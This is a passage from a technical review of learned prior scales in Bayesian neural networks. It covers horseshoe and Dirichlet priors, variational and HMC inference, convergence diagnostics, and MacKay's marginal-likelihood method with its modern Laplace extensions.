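They defend the substitution with a small example. They drew 100 numbers, half from a Cauchy distribution centred at 10 and half from one centred at −10, and fitted a misspecified model, a single Cauchy distribution with unknown centre. The exact posterior had two modes, but nearly all of its probability was at the positive one, so its predictions missed half the data. Stacking gave that mode a weight of 0.52 and predicted much better.

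This is a good argument when the goal is prediction and no single setting of the weights describes the data. It is weaker when the goal is to estimate the unknowns themselves. One can compute a stacked average of $\sigma_\alpha$, but it doesn't estimate the posterior mean or any other quantity with a clear meaning. The argument is also weaker when the spread of the mixture is read as epistemic uncertainty, because that spread depends on which modes the 50 chains happened to find.

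### Checking weights and checking predictions

Sign flips make R-hat unreliable for individual weights, just as reorderings do. If a weight is near 2 in one chain and near −2 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each, R-hat is above 4 even if both chains sample the same functions. The safe quantities to compare are those that all the copies share, such as the log-odds for a given test image, the log likelihood of the training data and the scales.

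Wiese and colleagues therefore recommend judging mixing by the functions rather than the weights. Within each chain, Yao and colleagues compare the first half of the draws with the second half, and they found it fairly easy to get this version of R-hat below 1.05 for most chains. They don't expect different chains to agree, so they add chains until the stacked mixture's predictive score levels off.

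That procedure cannot exclude an undiscovered mode, as they acknowledge. But it has an advantage over checks on parameters, which can also make chains look converged when they are not. In a Gaussian process regression on 20 observations, R-hat was below 1.05 for every parameter, but the eight chains still differed in how well they predicted.

### Dating stars with small networks

Scientists do use NUTS for networks when the problem is small. In *Unveiling the Power of Uncertainty*, Tamames Rodero, Moya Bedón and colleagues (2025) estimated the ages of stars from the proportions of chemical elements in their surfaces, which reflect when a star formed. They trained six networks on 328 stars of known age, each predicting one ratio of elements from a star's temperature, surface gravity, metal content and age. To date a new star, the model finds the ages that fit its measured ratios.

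In the best design, each network has six sigmoid units, for a total of 222 weights and offsets. The true properties of the training stars add 1,312 more unknowns, because the measurements contain errors. The model is hierarchical in those properties and learns their joint distribution from the data. The team fixed the prior scale of the network weights, trying values from 0.1 to 1 by hand, so this example is relevant to the computation but not to learned scales.

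The posterior for a single network with six outputs had several modes, so they gave each ratio its own network and sorted the offsets of the hidden units to remove equivalent reorderings. The average R-hat was still between 1.16 and 1.84 with three hidden units in one layer, but it was at most 1.013 with six. They point out that these averages, taken over all the parameters, can hide a few parameters with high values.

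Training usually took 1.5 to 2 days on ordinary processors, and up to 3.5 days for the best configuration. Each new star took about 20 minutes. Every iteration reached the default limit of 10 doublings, and 8,000 retained draws had an effective sample size of 827. That is about 10,000 gradient evaluations per effective draw, not counting warm-up. The limit was eventually raised to 14 doublings, which allows up to 16,383 steps per iteration.

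The final model's mean error on 23 test stars was 0.92 billion years, comparable to that of an earlier model built from linear regressions. A three-unit network that had clearly not converged, with an R-hat of 1.84, had an error of 0.87 billion years. With so few test stars the difference may be noise, but a low error evidently doesn't show that a model has converged.

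## Networks with a learned scale for every hidden unit

A single learned scale can only shrink or widen a whole layer at once. The 40 hidden units of the digit classifier shared $\sigma_\alpha$, so the posterior could not keep the useful units and shrink the rest toward zero. One remedy is to give each hidden unit its own scale, much as Neal's relevance determination does for each input.

Learning a scale for every hidden unit is meant to avoid choosing the number of units by trial and error. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors*, proposed starting with too many units and letting the posterior shrink the surplus. Christos Louizos and colleagues proposed the same idea independently that year. *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez, 2018) improved both the prior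 and the fitting method. Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez (2019) reused the 2017 title for a longer paper with more experiments.

### The horseshoe prior

Let hidden unit $k$ have incoming weights $w_{kj}$, counting its offset as one of them. The prior is

$$w_{kj} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_k^2), \qquad \sigma_k = \tau \lambda_k, \qquad \lambda_k \sim \text{HalfCauchy}(1), \qquad \tau \sim \text{HalfCauchy}(b).$$

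The layer has one global scale τ, and each unit has a local scale $\lambda_k$. A half-Cauchy variable with scale 1 has density $2/(\pi(1+\lambda^2))$ for positive λ. Its median is 1, but its heavy tail puts 6% of the probability above 10 and 0.6% above 100.

The heavy tail lets a few units have large scales when τ is small. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and τ = 0.01. Half of the units have a scale below 0.01, and about six have a scale above 1. With half-normal local scales, a unit with a scale above 1 would be practically impossible at that τ, so nearly all the units would have to be on or off together.

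When $\sigma_k$ is close to zero, so is every weight into unit $k$. The unit then outputs nearly the same value (zero, for tanh and ReLU units) whatever the input, so it stays in the network but has almost no effect. A separate scale for every weight would also produce many tiny weights, but they would be scattered among the units, and few units would have only tiny incoming weights. The output layer has an ordinary learned scale because the problem fixes the number of outputs.

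Carlos Carvalho, Nicholas Polson and James Scott introduced this prior in 2009, and the name comes from its effect in linear regression. If the inputs are roughly uncorrelated, the posterior mean of a coefficient is $1 - \kappa$ times its least-squares estimate, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + z^2\lambda^2}$$

and $z$ grows with τ and with the square root of the number of observations. A κ of 1 removes the coefficient and a κ of 0 leaves it alone. At $z = 1$, the half-Cauchy prior on λ gives κ the density $1/(\pi\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)})$, which is shaped like a horseshoe. It puts 20% of its probability below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9.

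Units that escape have almost no regularisation, which is a problem when data are scarce. Ghosh and colleagues therefore adopted the regularised horseshoe, which Juho Piironen and Aki Vehtari had proposed for regression. It replaces $\sigma_k^2$ with

$$\tilde\sigma_k^2 = \frac{c^2 \sigma_k^2}{c^2 + \sigma_k^2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{\tilde\sigma_k^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2} + \frac{1}{c^2}.$$

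With $c = 2$, a scale of 0.01 stays at 0.01, a scale of 1 becomes 0.89 and a scale of 100 becomes 2. Thus $c$ acts as ordinary weight decay for the units that remain. It also has a hyperprior, an inverse-gamma distribution on $c^2$ with shape 2 and scale 6.

The user must still set $b$ in this hierarchy. The 2017 paper used $b = 1$ and the later ones used $b = 10^{-5}$. At the smaller value, the prior probability that a given unit has $\sigma_k$ above 1 is about 1 in 20,000, so a layer drawn from the prior would typically be nearly empty.

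### Replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution

These papers rely on variational inference, which fits a simple distribution $q$ to the posterior by optimisation. Let θ stand for all the weights and scales. The measure of mismatch between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. For any $q$,

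$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\big)}_{\mathcal{L}(q)} \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising $\mathcal{L}$ lowers the mismatch with the posterior by the same amount. The last term is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, usually called the evidence lower bound. Computing it doesn't require the marginal likelihood. One of its terms rewards fitting the data and the other penalizes moving away from the prior.

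In the simplest version, $q$ treats all the unknowns as independent. Each weight has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and each scale has a log-normal distribution. At each training step, the program draws standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, sets each weight to $m + s\varepsilon$, and runs one forward and backward pass on a batch of data to get gradients for $m$ and $s$. A step therefore takes about as much computation as in ordinary training, but there are twice as many numbers to store.

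### What independence gets wrong

The best independent Gaussian approximation to a Gaussian posterior gives each unknown the spread it would have if all the others were held fixed. That spread is usually too small. Suppose a prediction is the sum of 1,000 weights, each with an $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior, and the data determine the sum to within 0.1. In the exact posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of almost 1, because changes in the other weights can offset a change in it. The independent approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1 + 100} \approx 0.1$.

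The approximation then makes the weights ten times too certain and the prediction far too uncertain, because it loses the correlations that made the errors in the weights cancel. A sum of 1,000 independent weights with standard deviation 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 3.2, whereas the data determine the sum to within 0.1.

Both effects matter in networks. Ghosh and colleagues fitted independent approximations $q$ to networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 ReLU units, with $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ priors and 20 to 200 noisy points from a sine curve. They ran each fit from thirty random starts and kept the one with the highest bound. With more units and the same data, the predictions became more uncertain and $q$ moved closer to the prior. The largest network has 3,001 weights and offsets, and the bound includes a penalty for each one that moves away from the prior. With only 20 data points, fitting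 the data better doesn't outweigh the penalties for most of the weights, so the optimum leaves them close to the prior.

Narrowing the prior in proportion to the layer's width, as Neal recommends, did not fix this. Approximations that kept some correlations between the weights improved the fit, even with the original prior. Much of the failure therefore comes from the approximation rather than the Gaussian prior.

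If $q$ treats $\sigma_k$ and the weights as independent, its distribution for $\sigma_k$ is about as narrow as the conditional distribution that Neal's Gibbs step samples from. With 50 incoming weights, the spread is 10%, even if the data leave the scale uncertain by a factor of five. Independence also removes the dependence that switches units off, since a small scale no longer implies small weights.

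### Restoring the link between weights and scales

The non-centred form, $w_{kj} = \sigma_k z_{kj}$, restores part of the dependence between the scale and the weights. Even if $q$ treats $\sigma_k$ and the standardised weights $z_{kj}$ as independent, halving $\sigma_k$ halves every weight into unit $k$.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on points labelled by a network with two hidden units. They fitted networks with 15 hidden units, and all of them predicted well. The Gaussian prior shrank no units. The centred horseshoe shrank some but had trouble recovering the true structure. The non-centred version removed all but two units, and could still do so when the network started with 100.

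As in the non-centred funnel, informative data still make the standardised weights shrink when the scale grows. To represent this, the 2018 paper gives the standardised weights into a unit and the logarithm of its local scale a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance

$$V_k\,(\Psi + h h^\top),$$

where Ψ is diagonal, $h$ is a vector and $V_k$ is a single number for unit $k$. The vector $h$ determines how the weights move when the log scale moves. This takes few parameters. For 13 inputs and 500 hidden units, the structured version describes the spread of the weights and local scales with 530 numbers, compared with 7,500 for the independent version.

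This saving requires every unit in the layer to have the same Ψ and $h$. If the weights into one unit are mostly positive and those into another mostly negative, the two sets should move in opposite directions when their scales rise, but the approximation moves them in the same direction. It therefore captures only some of the dependence.

After fitting, the program can delete a unit if $\tau\lambda_k$ has more than a 90% probability of being below a threshold, usually 0.001. This probability is easy to compute because the product of two log-normal variables is also log-normal.

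### Experiments from 2017 to 2019

On ten standard regression data sets, ranging from 308 to 515,345 observations, the regularised horseshoe consistently predicted better than the plain one, with larger gains on the smaller sets. Networks with 500 hidden units predicted about equally well with the independent and the structured approximations. But the structured approximation shrank the surplus units much more strongly and consistently, while shrinkage under the independent one varied with the random start.

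Ghosh and colleagues also used the networks as simulators for reinforcement learning. They trained a network to predict the next state of a task, trained an agent inside that simulator, and then scored the agent on the original task. The network learned from 346 examples for a navigation task and 822 for acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright. The table compares a fixed $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior with the regularised horseshoe and structured approximation.

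| Task and hidden layers | Prediction error, fixed prior | Prediction error, horseshoe | Reward, fixed prior | Reward, horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 500 units | 0.187 | 0.058 | 975 | 995 |
| Navigation, 100 + 100 units | 0.089 | 0.061 | 967 | 993 |
| Acrobot, 500 units | 0.924 | 0.558 | −157 | −108 |
| Acrobot, 100 + 100 units | 0.710 | 0.656 | −23 | −18 |

The horseshoe network did better in every row of the table. For acrobot, though, changing the number of layers affected the reward more than changing the prior. The fixed scale of 1 is also a weak baseline for a layer of 500 units, for the reasons Neal gave. The table doesn't include a tuned scale or a single learned scale per layer.

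Variational inference takes little computation compared with sampling. On recordings of aircraft-handling gestures, 500 passes over the data took one to two hours on an ordinary processor for a network with two layers of 400 units, and around eight hours with two layers of 1,200. Fixing the standard deviation of all the standardised weights in $q$ at 1 nearly halved the time but slightly reduced accuracy.

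Ghosh and colleagues compared the structured approximation with HMC only once, on a network with ten hidden units trained on 20 points. They drew 1,000 samples with Riemannian HMC, and the two predictive distributions looked similar. The researchers doubted the agreement would persist with larger networks and more data, and they left reliable HMC for such priors to future work.

### Removing the scales from the optimisation

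In 2021, Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a way to treat the scales without optimising them at all. Their method gives each weight its own scale, so it has no mechanism for switching off whole units. Let $1/\sigma^2$ have a gamma prior with shape $a$ and rate $b$. For a weight whose Gaussian in $q$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the best distribution for σ² is

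$$\text{Inverse-Gamma}\Big(a + \tfrac12,\;\; b + \tfrac12(m^2 + s^2)\Big).$$

This is Neal's Gibbs formula for a single weight, with $w^2$ replaced by its average under $q$. Substituting it into the bound removes σ and leaves, for each weight, the penalty

$$\big(a + \tfrac12\big)\log\Big(b + \tfrac12(m^2 + s^2)\Big) - \tfrac12 \log s^2.$$

The first term resembles the logarithmic penalty that made joint maximisation of weights and scales collapse to zero, but $b$ keeps it finite. The second term favours spread, which accounts for volume. A weight that the data do not constrain has $m = 0$ and $s^2 = b/a$ at the optimum. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$, its standard deviation is 0.14, compared with 1 under a fixed $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior, so it adds much less noise to the predictions.

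Tomczak and colleagues also derived a bound in which each weight's prior mean is unknown and the scale is fixed. The table gives test results for a network with two layers of 400 units on MNIST digits and for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | MNIST error | MNIST log predictive density | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
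| Fixed Gaussian prior | 2.42% | −0.094 | 22.92% | −0.68 |
| Learned scales | 2.13% | −0.068 | 20.22% | −0.59 |
| Learned means | 1.34% | −0.047 | 13.34% | −0.39 |
| Learned means and scales | 1.45% | −0.049 | 13.75% | −0.41 |
| Ordinary training | – | – | 15.31% | −0.93 |

Learned scales alone helped a little, but on CIFAR-10 the error stayed well above that of ordinary training. Learning the means helped much more, but this is not good evidence for hierarchical priors. If a weight has variance γ around an unknown mean, and the mean has an $\mathcal{N}(0, A)$ prior, then the weight has an $\mathcal{N}(0, \gamma + A)$ prior, so exact inference would give the same answer as a fixed Gaussian prior with that variance.

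The improvement must therefore come from the approximation. The new bound penalises $m^2$ as weakly as the wide prior does, while holding $s$ near the narrow value $\sqrt\gamma$. In a small ReLU network, Tomczak and colleagues found that this weak penalty let the offsets of unneeded units fall to about −2. This kept those units switched off, so their random weights no longer disturbed the output.

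### Sampling 16 hidden units in Stan

Because variational results mix the effect of the prior with the effect of the approximation, a cleaner test of the prior needs sampling. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran one in Stan. They added a further level to the hierarchy that divides each unit's variance among its $p$ inputs:

$$w_{kj} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \tau^2 \lambda_k^2\, \xi_{kj}), \qquad (\xi_{k1}, \dots, \xi_{kp}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha).$$

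A Dirichlet distribution generates positive shares that add up to 1, so a larger share for one input to a unit leaves less for the others. With ten inputs and α = 0.1, the value in the published code, the squared shares add up to 0.55 on average, slightly more than the 0.5 that two equal shares would give. The prior has two versions. In the Dirichlet horseshoe, the local scale $\lambda_k$ is half-Cauchy. In the Dirichlet Student-t, it is half-Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a lighter tail. Both use the regularisation with $c$ and the non-centred form.

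The hyperprior on τ requires a guess $p_0$ at how many inputs matter. Its scale is

$$\tau_0 = \frac{p_0}{p - p_0}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt N},$$

with $s$ the noise standard deviation. Arnstad and colleagues used $p_0 = 4$ throughout, so for ten inputs and $s = 1$ the scale is 0.067 with 100 observations and 0.030 with 500.

Their main test used simulated data with ten inputs, of which five affect the output:

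$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + 20\big(x_3 - \tfrac12\big)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \text{noise}.$$

The noise had a standard deviation of 1. The networks had one layer of 16 tanh units, with 193 weights and offsets in total. For each prior they ran four NUTS chains, each with 1,000 warm-up iterations and 1,000 draws, and averaged the root mean squared error over five data sets of each size. They did this separately for independent and correlated inputs.

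| Prior | 100 points | 200 points | 500 points | 100 points, correlated | 500 points, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 2.55 | 1.14 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.36 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.85 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.05 |

The hierarchical priors had the lowest errors at every size, but with independent inputs the best one's advantage over the Gaussian prior fell from 0.71 at 100 points to 0.04 at 500. Some of this narrowing comes from the noise, which keeps even a perfect model's error at about 1. Subtracting the noise variance leaves the error in the function itself. At 100 points this error was about 2.4 with the Gaussian prior and 1.6 with the best alternative, and at 500 points it was about 0.57 and 0.47. The relative gain fell from a third to about a sixth,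 a slower decline than the table suggests.

The regularised horseshoe alone accounts for 0.52 of the 0.71 gain at 100 points, so most of that gain doesn't depend on the Dirichlet level. The Dirichlet horseshoe did worse than the regularised horseshoe at that size. Replacing the Dirichlet shares with independent ones gave almost the same predictions in every other case too, although the networks were less sparse.

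Results on real data were similar. The abalone data set contains eight measurements for each of 4,177 shellfish, and the task is to predict the number of rings in the shell, which indicates age. Arnstad and colleagues held out 20% of the data for testing and trained on fractions of the rest.

| Prior | Error, 10% of data | Error, 20% | Error, all | Log predictive density, 10% | Log predictive density, all |
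|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.92 | 2.66 | 1.99 | −2.53 | −2.10 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.58 | 2.24 | 1.95 | −2.43 | −2.09 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.97 | −2.37 | −2.10 |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 2.70 | 2.24 | 1.96 | −2.50 | −2.09 |

With all the data, the priors differ by less than 0.02 in log predictive density on a single split. In a third test, classifying breast tumours, the hierarchical priors got 110 of 114 test cases right and the Gaussian prior got 107.

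The Dirichlet priors stand out more clearly when weights are deleted. Setting the smallest weights in each posterior draw to zero barely changed the error on the abalone data until about 90% of the weights were gone for the Dirichlet horseshoe and 80% for the Dirichlet Student-t. With the Gaussian prior and the regularised horseshoe, the error began to rise at 40–50%. On these data, the network had more effective parameters under the regularised horseshoe than under the Gaussian prior, which surprised Arnstad and colleagues.

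### How much the comparison can show

The differences from the Gaussian prior depend on that prior's scale, which Arnstad and colleagues do not report. They call the Gaussian prior the baseline and describe fixed Gaussians as the usual choice, so the scale was probably fixed. If it was 1, the comparison mixes the benefit of learning the scales with the harm of a poorly chosen fixed scale. A Gaussian prior with a tuned scale, or with one learned scale per layer, would separate the two effects, but the experiments include neither.

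A tuned scale might well close part of the gap, but finding it would take several complete runs, whereas the hierarchical model needs only one. A 2026 geophysics application used hyperpriors to avoid tuning runs.

The sampler's diagnostics raise a second doubt. To check convergence, Arnstad and colleagues repeated the simulated-data runs with 5,000 warm-up iterations and 2,000 draws per chain. R-hat for the network's output was at most 1.021, with the highest value for the Dirichlet Student-t at 100 points. The sampled parameters looked much worse under the Dirichlet priors:

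| Prior | Divergences per draw, 100 points | Divergences per draw, 500 points | Median ESS per draw, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.90 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.72 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 0.586 | 0.186 | 0.24 |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 0.346 | 0.160 | 0.24 |

(They define the number of draws per chain. If the divergences are a total over four chains, the true rates are a quarter of these, which would still be 15% for the worst case.)

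The small shares are a likely cause of the divergences, since the regularised horseshoe also has local scales but hardly diverged. With α = 0.1 and ten inputs, about a quarter of the shares are below one in a million under the prior, while others are close to 1. The prior scales of the weights into a single unit can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Non-centring removes this variation from the prior, but the likelihood brings some of it back.

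Arnstad and colleagues tried smaller steps, longer trajectories and other hyperpriors. They found that these mostly improved the diagnostics without changing the predictions much, so they attribute the problem to the general difficulty of sampling Bayesian networks. The stable predictions are reasonable reassurance about the test errors but less so about sparsity, because the pruning results depend on regions where the scales are very small, and divergent chains tend to miss those regions.

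Arnstad and colleagues report no running times. At Stan's default limit of 1,023 leapfrog steps per iteration, a chain of 2,000 iterations would compute at most about 2 million gradients, each over the whole training set. The variational fits to the gesture data made 500 passes over the training set. With a few hundred observations and 16 hidden units, even 2 million gradients are feasible, and learned scales also helped most in this setting. Arnstad and colleagues leave much larger networks to future work and expect that these may need either substantially more computing or methods beyond standard HMC.

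## Fitting the scales instead of sampling them, from MacKay to language-model adapters

Fitting the scales avoids the computation needed to sample them and takes only a few rounds of ordinary training. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around the trained weights, used it to estimate the marginal likelihood, and chose the prior scales that maximized that estimate. Each scale is then a single fitted number rather than a distribution.

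### A Gaussian around the trained weights

MacKay works with the precision α = 1/σ², so the weight-decay coefficient is α/2. With α held fixed, ordinary training finds a peak of the posterior, $w^*$. Close to a smooth peak the log posterior is roughly quadratic, and a quadratic log density is a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation uses this Gaussian in place of the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D, \alpha) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(w;\; w^*,\; (H + \alpha I)^{-1}\big)$$

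Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, without the weight decay, at $w^*$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ measure how sharply the loss curves along $n$ perpendicular directions in weight space. Variational inference optimises the widths of its Gaussian, whereas the Laplace approximation computes its widths from the curvature after training.

The marginal likelihood is the integral of likelihood times prior. For a Gaussian shape, that integral is the height of the peak times its width, up to a constant, which gives

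$$\log p(D \mid \alpha) \approx \log p(D \mid w^*) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j (w_j^*)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \log\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda_a}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The first term measures the fit, and the second is the weight-decay penalty. The third increases with each direction in which the data narrow the posterior. A direction with α = 5 and λ = 495 adds ln 10 = 2.3, because the posterior there is ten times narrower than the prior. A direction with λ = 0 adds nothing. Widening the prior lowers the weight-decay penalty but raises the third term, so an intermediate α is usually best.

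### The update rule

To find the best α, set the derivative of this expression to zero. Changing α also moves $w^*$, but $w^*$ already maximises the first two terms together, so the movement makes no difference to first order. If the eigenvalues stay constant as α changes, which is exact for a linear model, the condition is

$$\alpha \sum_j (w_j^*)^2 = \sum_a \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \alpha} = \gamma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\sum_j (w_j^*)^2}.$$

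The quantity γ is the effective number of weights that the data determine. At α = 5, a direction with λ = 95 adds 0.95 to γ and a direction with λ = 0.05 adds 0.01.

Suppose training the 241-weight network from the first section gives γ = 30 and a sum of squared weights of 6. Then α = 30/6 = 5 and σ = 1/√5, or about 0.45. Since γ and the trained weights both depend on α, one retrains with the new value, recomputes γ and repeats until α converges.

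Dividing the sum of squares by all 241 weights would give a σ of only 0.16. Weight decay has pushed the undetermined weights to nearly zero, and counting them as evidence about the scale makes the estimate too small. Retraining with the smaller scale would shrink the weights again, which leads to the collapse described under Neal's funnel.

The trained solution also differs from a typical draw from the posterior, in which the undetermined weights are spread out rather than close to zero. In the example, this spread adds (241 − 30)/5 = 42.2 to the expected sum of squares, bringing it to 48.2, and 241/48.2 is again 5. MacKay proves in *Hyperparameters* that this agreement holds in general for a Gaussian posterior. The Gibbs formula in Neal's sampler would therefore give a similar scale if applied to a typical draw.

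### One scale or several on the robot arm

MacKay tested the method on the robot-arm problem, which Neal also used. With one α shared by every weight and offset, the marginal likelihood poorly predicted which networks would do well on test data. When he gave separate scales to the input weights, the hidden units' offsets and the output layer, the marginal likelihood rose and correlated well with the test error. The update rule for each group $c$ is $\alpha_c = \gamma_c / \sum_{j \in c} w_j^2$, where $\gamma_c$ is the group's share of γ.

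A single scale for all the weights is a poor assumption because the right size for each weight depends on the units of measurement. If the joint angles are in degrees instead of radians, the inputs are 57 times larger, so the input weights have to be 57 times smaller to give the same function, while the output weights stay the same. One σ then has to cover weights of very different sizes and fits neither group. MacKay concluded more generally that the marginal likelihood can help detect poor assumptions, and that it correlates well with test performance when the model suits the problem.

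### What a single fitted number leaves out

The data determine log α only to within about √(2/γ), and log σ to within half of that. This makes σ uncertain by about 13% when γ = 30 and by a factor of about 1.5 when γ = 3. Sampling the scale would carry this uncertainty into the predictions, but fitting a single value leaves it out.

If σ is fixed, a weight that the data don't constrain has a Gaussian distribution and exceeds 3σ in absolute value with probability 0.3%. If σ is uncertain, the weight has approximately a Student-t distribution with γ degrees of freedom, and the probability is 0.5% for γ = 30 and 6% for γ = 3. A fitted scale therefore understates the risk of large errors when few weights share a scale or when data are scarce. This matters most for inputs far from the training data, where the prior has the most influence on the output. Near the training data, the outputs hardly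 depend on α.

MacKay considers γ as small as 3 often sufficient, because predictions tend to be insensitive to changes in α of a factor of about $e$. He also shows that the error from fitting α is concentrated in the direction in which all the weights grow or shrink together. His example has four widgets whose values are measured as 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, with noise of standard deviation 1. The fitted α is 0.124, and the estimates are 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, each with an error bar of about 0.9. MacKay's correction for the uncertainty in α increases the error bar by about 3% for a single widget and by 10% for the sum of the four values with their signs aligned.

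Fitting can also set σ to zero when its true value is positive. When each measurement has noise of variance 1, the fitted σ² for widgets like these is the mean square of the measurements minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Measurements of 0.5, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.1 have a mean square of 0.59, so the fitted σ is zero and the method estimates all four values as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. If the true σ is 0.5, this happens in 47% of samples of four widgets and in 7% of samples of 100. In a network, the same failure would set a whole group of weights to zero with no uncertainty. A posterior distribution for σ would still include values near 0.5.

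An alternative is to integrate α out of the prior first and then maximise over the weights. MacKay shows that this can do much worse, although it looks more thoroughly Bayesian. He adds four unmeasured widgets to the original four, which should change nothing. The fitted α stays at 0.124 because the new widgets add nothing to γ. Integrating α out first makes the effective α 79 and shrinks all four original estimates to 0.04 or less in absolute value. The resulting density has a very high peak that contains little probability, for the reason given under Neal's funnel. MacKay's rule is to integrate over as many variables as possible before maximising, which for a network means integrating over the weights, since they far outnumber the scales.

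### Layer scales in deep networks

MacKay's method needs the eigenvalues of an $n \times n$ matrix, where $n$ is the number of weights. This is easy for 241 weights but impossible for millions. A version that scales would be valuable, because trying every combination of five values for each of 20 layer scales would take about $10^{14}$ training runs. In his account of an energy-prediction competition, MacKay pointed out that the gradient of the marginal likelihood can be used to adjust many scales at once, without a validation set.

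*Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to modern networks by learning the scales during a single training run. Each layer has its own precision, initially 1. Every few passes over the data, the program estimates the curvature, takes up to 100 gradient steps on the precisions to raise the marginal likelihood, and then resumes training the weights.

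Two approximations make this feasible. The Gauss–Newton approximation builds the curvature from first derivatives of the network's outputs, which ensures that no eigenvalue is negative. The Kronecker-factored approximation treats layers as independent and represents each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 25.6 billion entries, while the two factors together have 320,000. The layer's eigenvalues are products of the factors' eigenvalues, and they need to be computed only once for all 100 steps because only α changes.

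The formula assumes that the weights are at a peak, which is false in the middle of training. Immer and colleagues tried a version without this assumption, but it took more computation and gave poor results, so they kept the simpler formula. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) also relies on the observation that the method works in practice without the weights reaching a peak.

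Training took about twice as long as a single run with fixed scales when the Kronecker-factored curvature was computed every ten passes. The image networks trained for 300 passes, so the total is roughly equivalent to 600 passes with fixed scales. Neal's sampler made 100,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 images, although for a different network. The table compares layer scales fitted in this way with scales chosen by cross-validation or taken from earlier work.

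| Data and network | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, fitted scales | Log predictive density, baseline | Log predictive density, fitted scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.09% | 89.83% | −0.347 | −0.305 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 91.39% | 92.06% | −0.258 | −0.233 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.41% | 80.46% | −0.680 | −0.644 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.73% | 86.11% | −1.060 | −0.595 |

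The fitted scales did better in every row. On CIFAR-10, though, the residual network's baseline reached the same accuracy once both methods trained on randomly altered copies of the images, while the fitted scales still had a higher log predictive density.

Immer and colleagues also tried keeping only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, an approximation MacKay had called "no good". It worked about as well as the Kronecker factors for convolutional networks, but worse than the baseline for fully connected ones.

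The method matched or beat cross-validated alternatives on six of eight small regression problems. It did worst on the yacht data, which has 308 observations. Its log predictive density there was −5.89 with the full Gauss–Newton matrix and −1.48 with the Kronecker version, compared with −1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation. The full matrix approximates the curvature more accurately, so the failure must have another cause, perhaps fitting the scales to so few observations.

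These regression predictions came from the single trained network $w^*$, and averaging over the Gaussian posterior did not improve them further. The fitted scales evidently acted as well-chosen weight decay, so the results are good evidence for choosing scales by marginal likelihood but weaker evidence that the Laplace posterior gives useful epistemic uncertainty.

### Marginal likelihood and generalisation

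Immer and colleagues also used the marginal likelihood to rank about 40 architectures per data set. Its ranking had a correlation of 97% with the ranking by test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 69% on Fashion-MNIST. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, dispute that such agreement is reliable. Their argument starts from an exact identity:

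$$\log p(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$$

The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities a model assigns to each observation given the ones before it. The last terms resemble a test on new data, but the first terms depend mainly on the prior, and all terms have equal weight. A model with a vague prior can therefore have a low marginal likelihood because of the early terms and still predict well after training.

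In the 241-weight example, making σ ten times larger raises the penalties for the 30 determined directions by a total of 30 × ln 10 ≈ 69 and lowers the weight-decay penalty by about 15. The log marginal likelihood therefore falls by about 54, although predictions near the data barely change.

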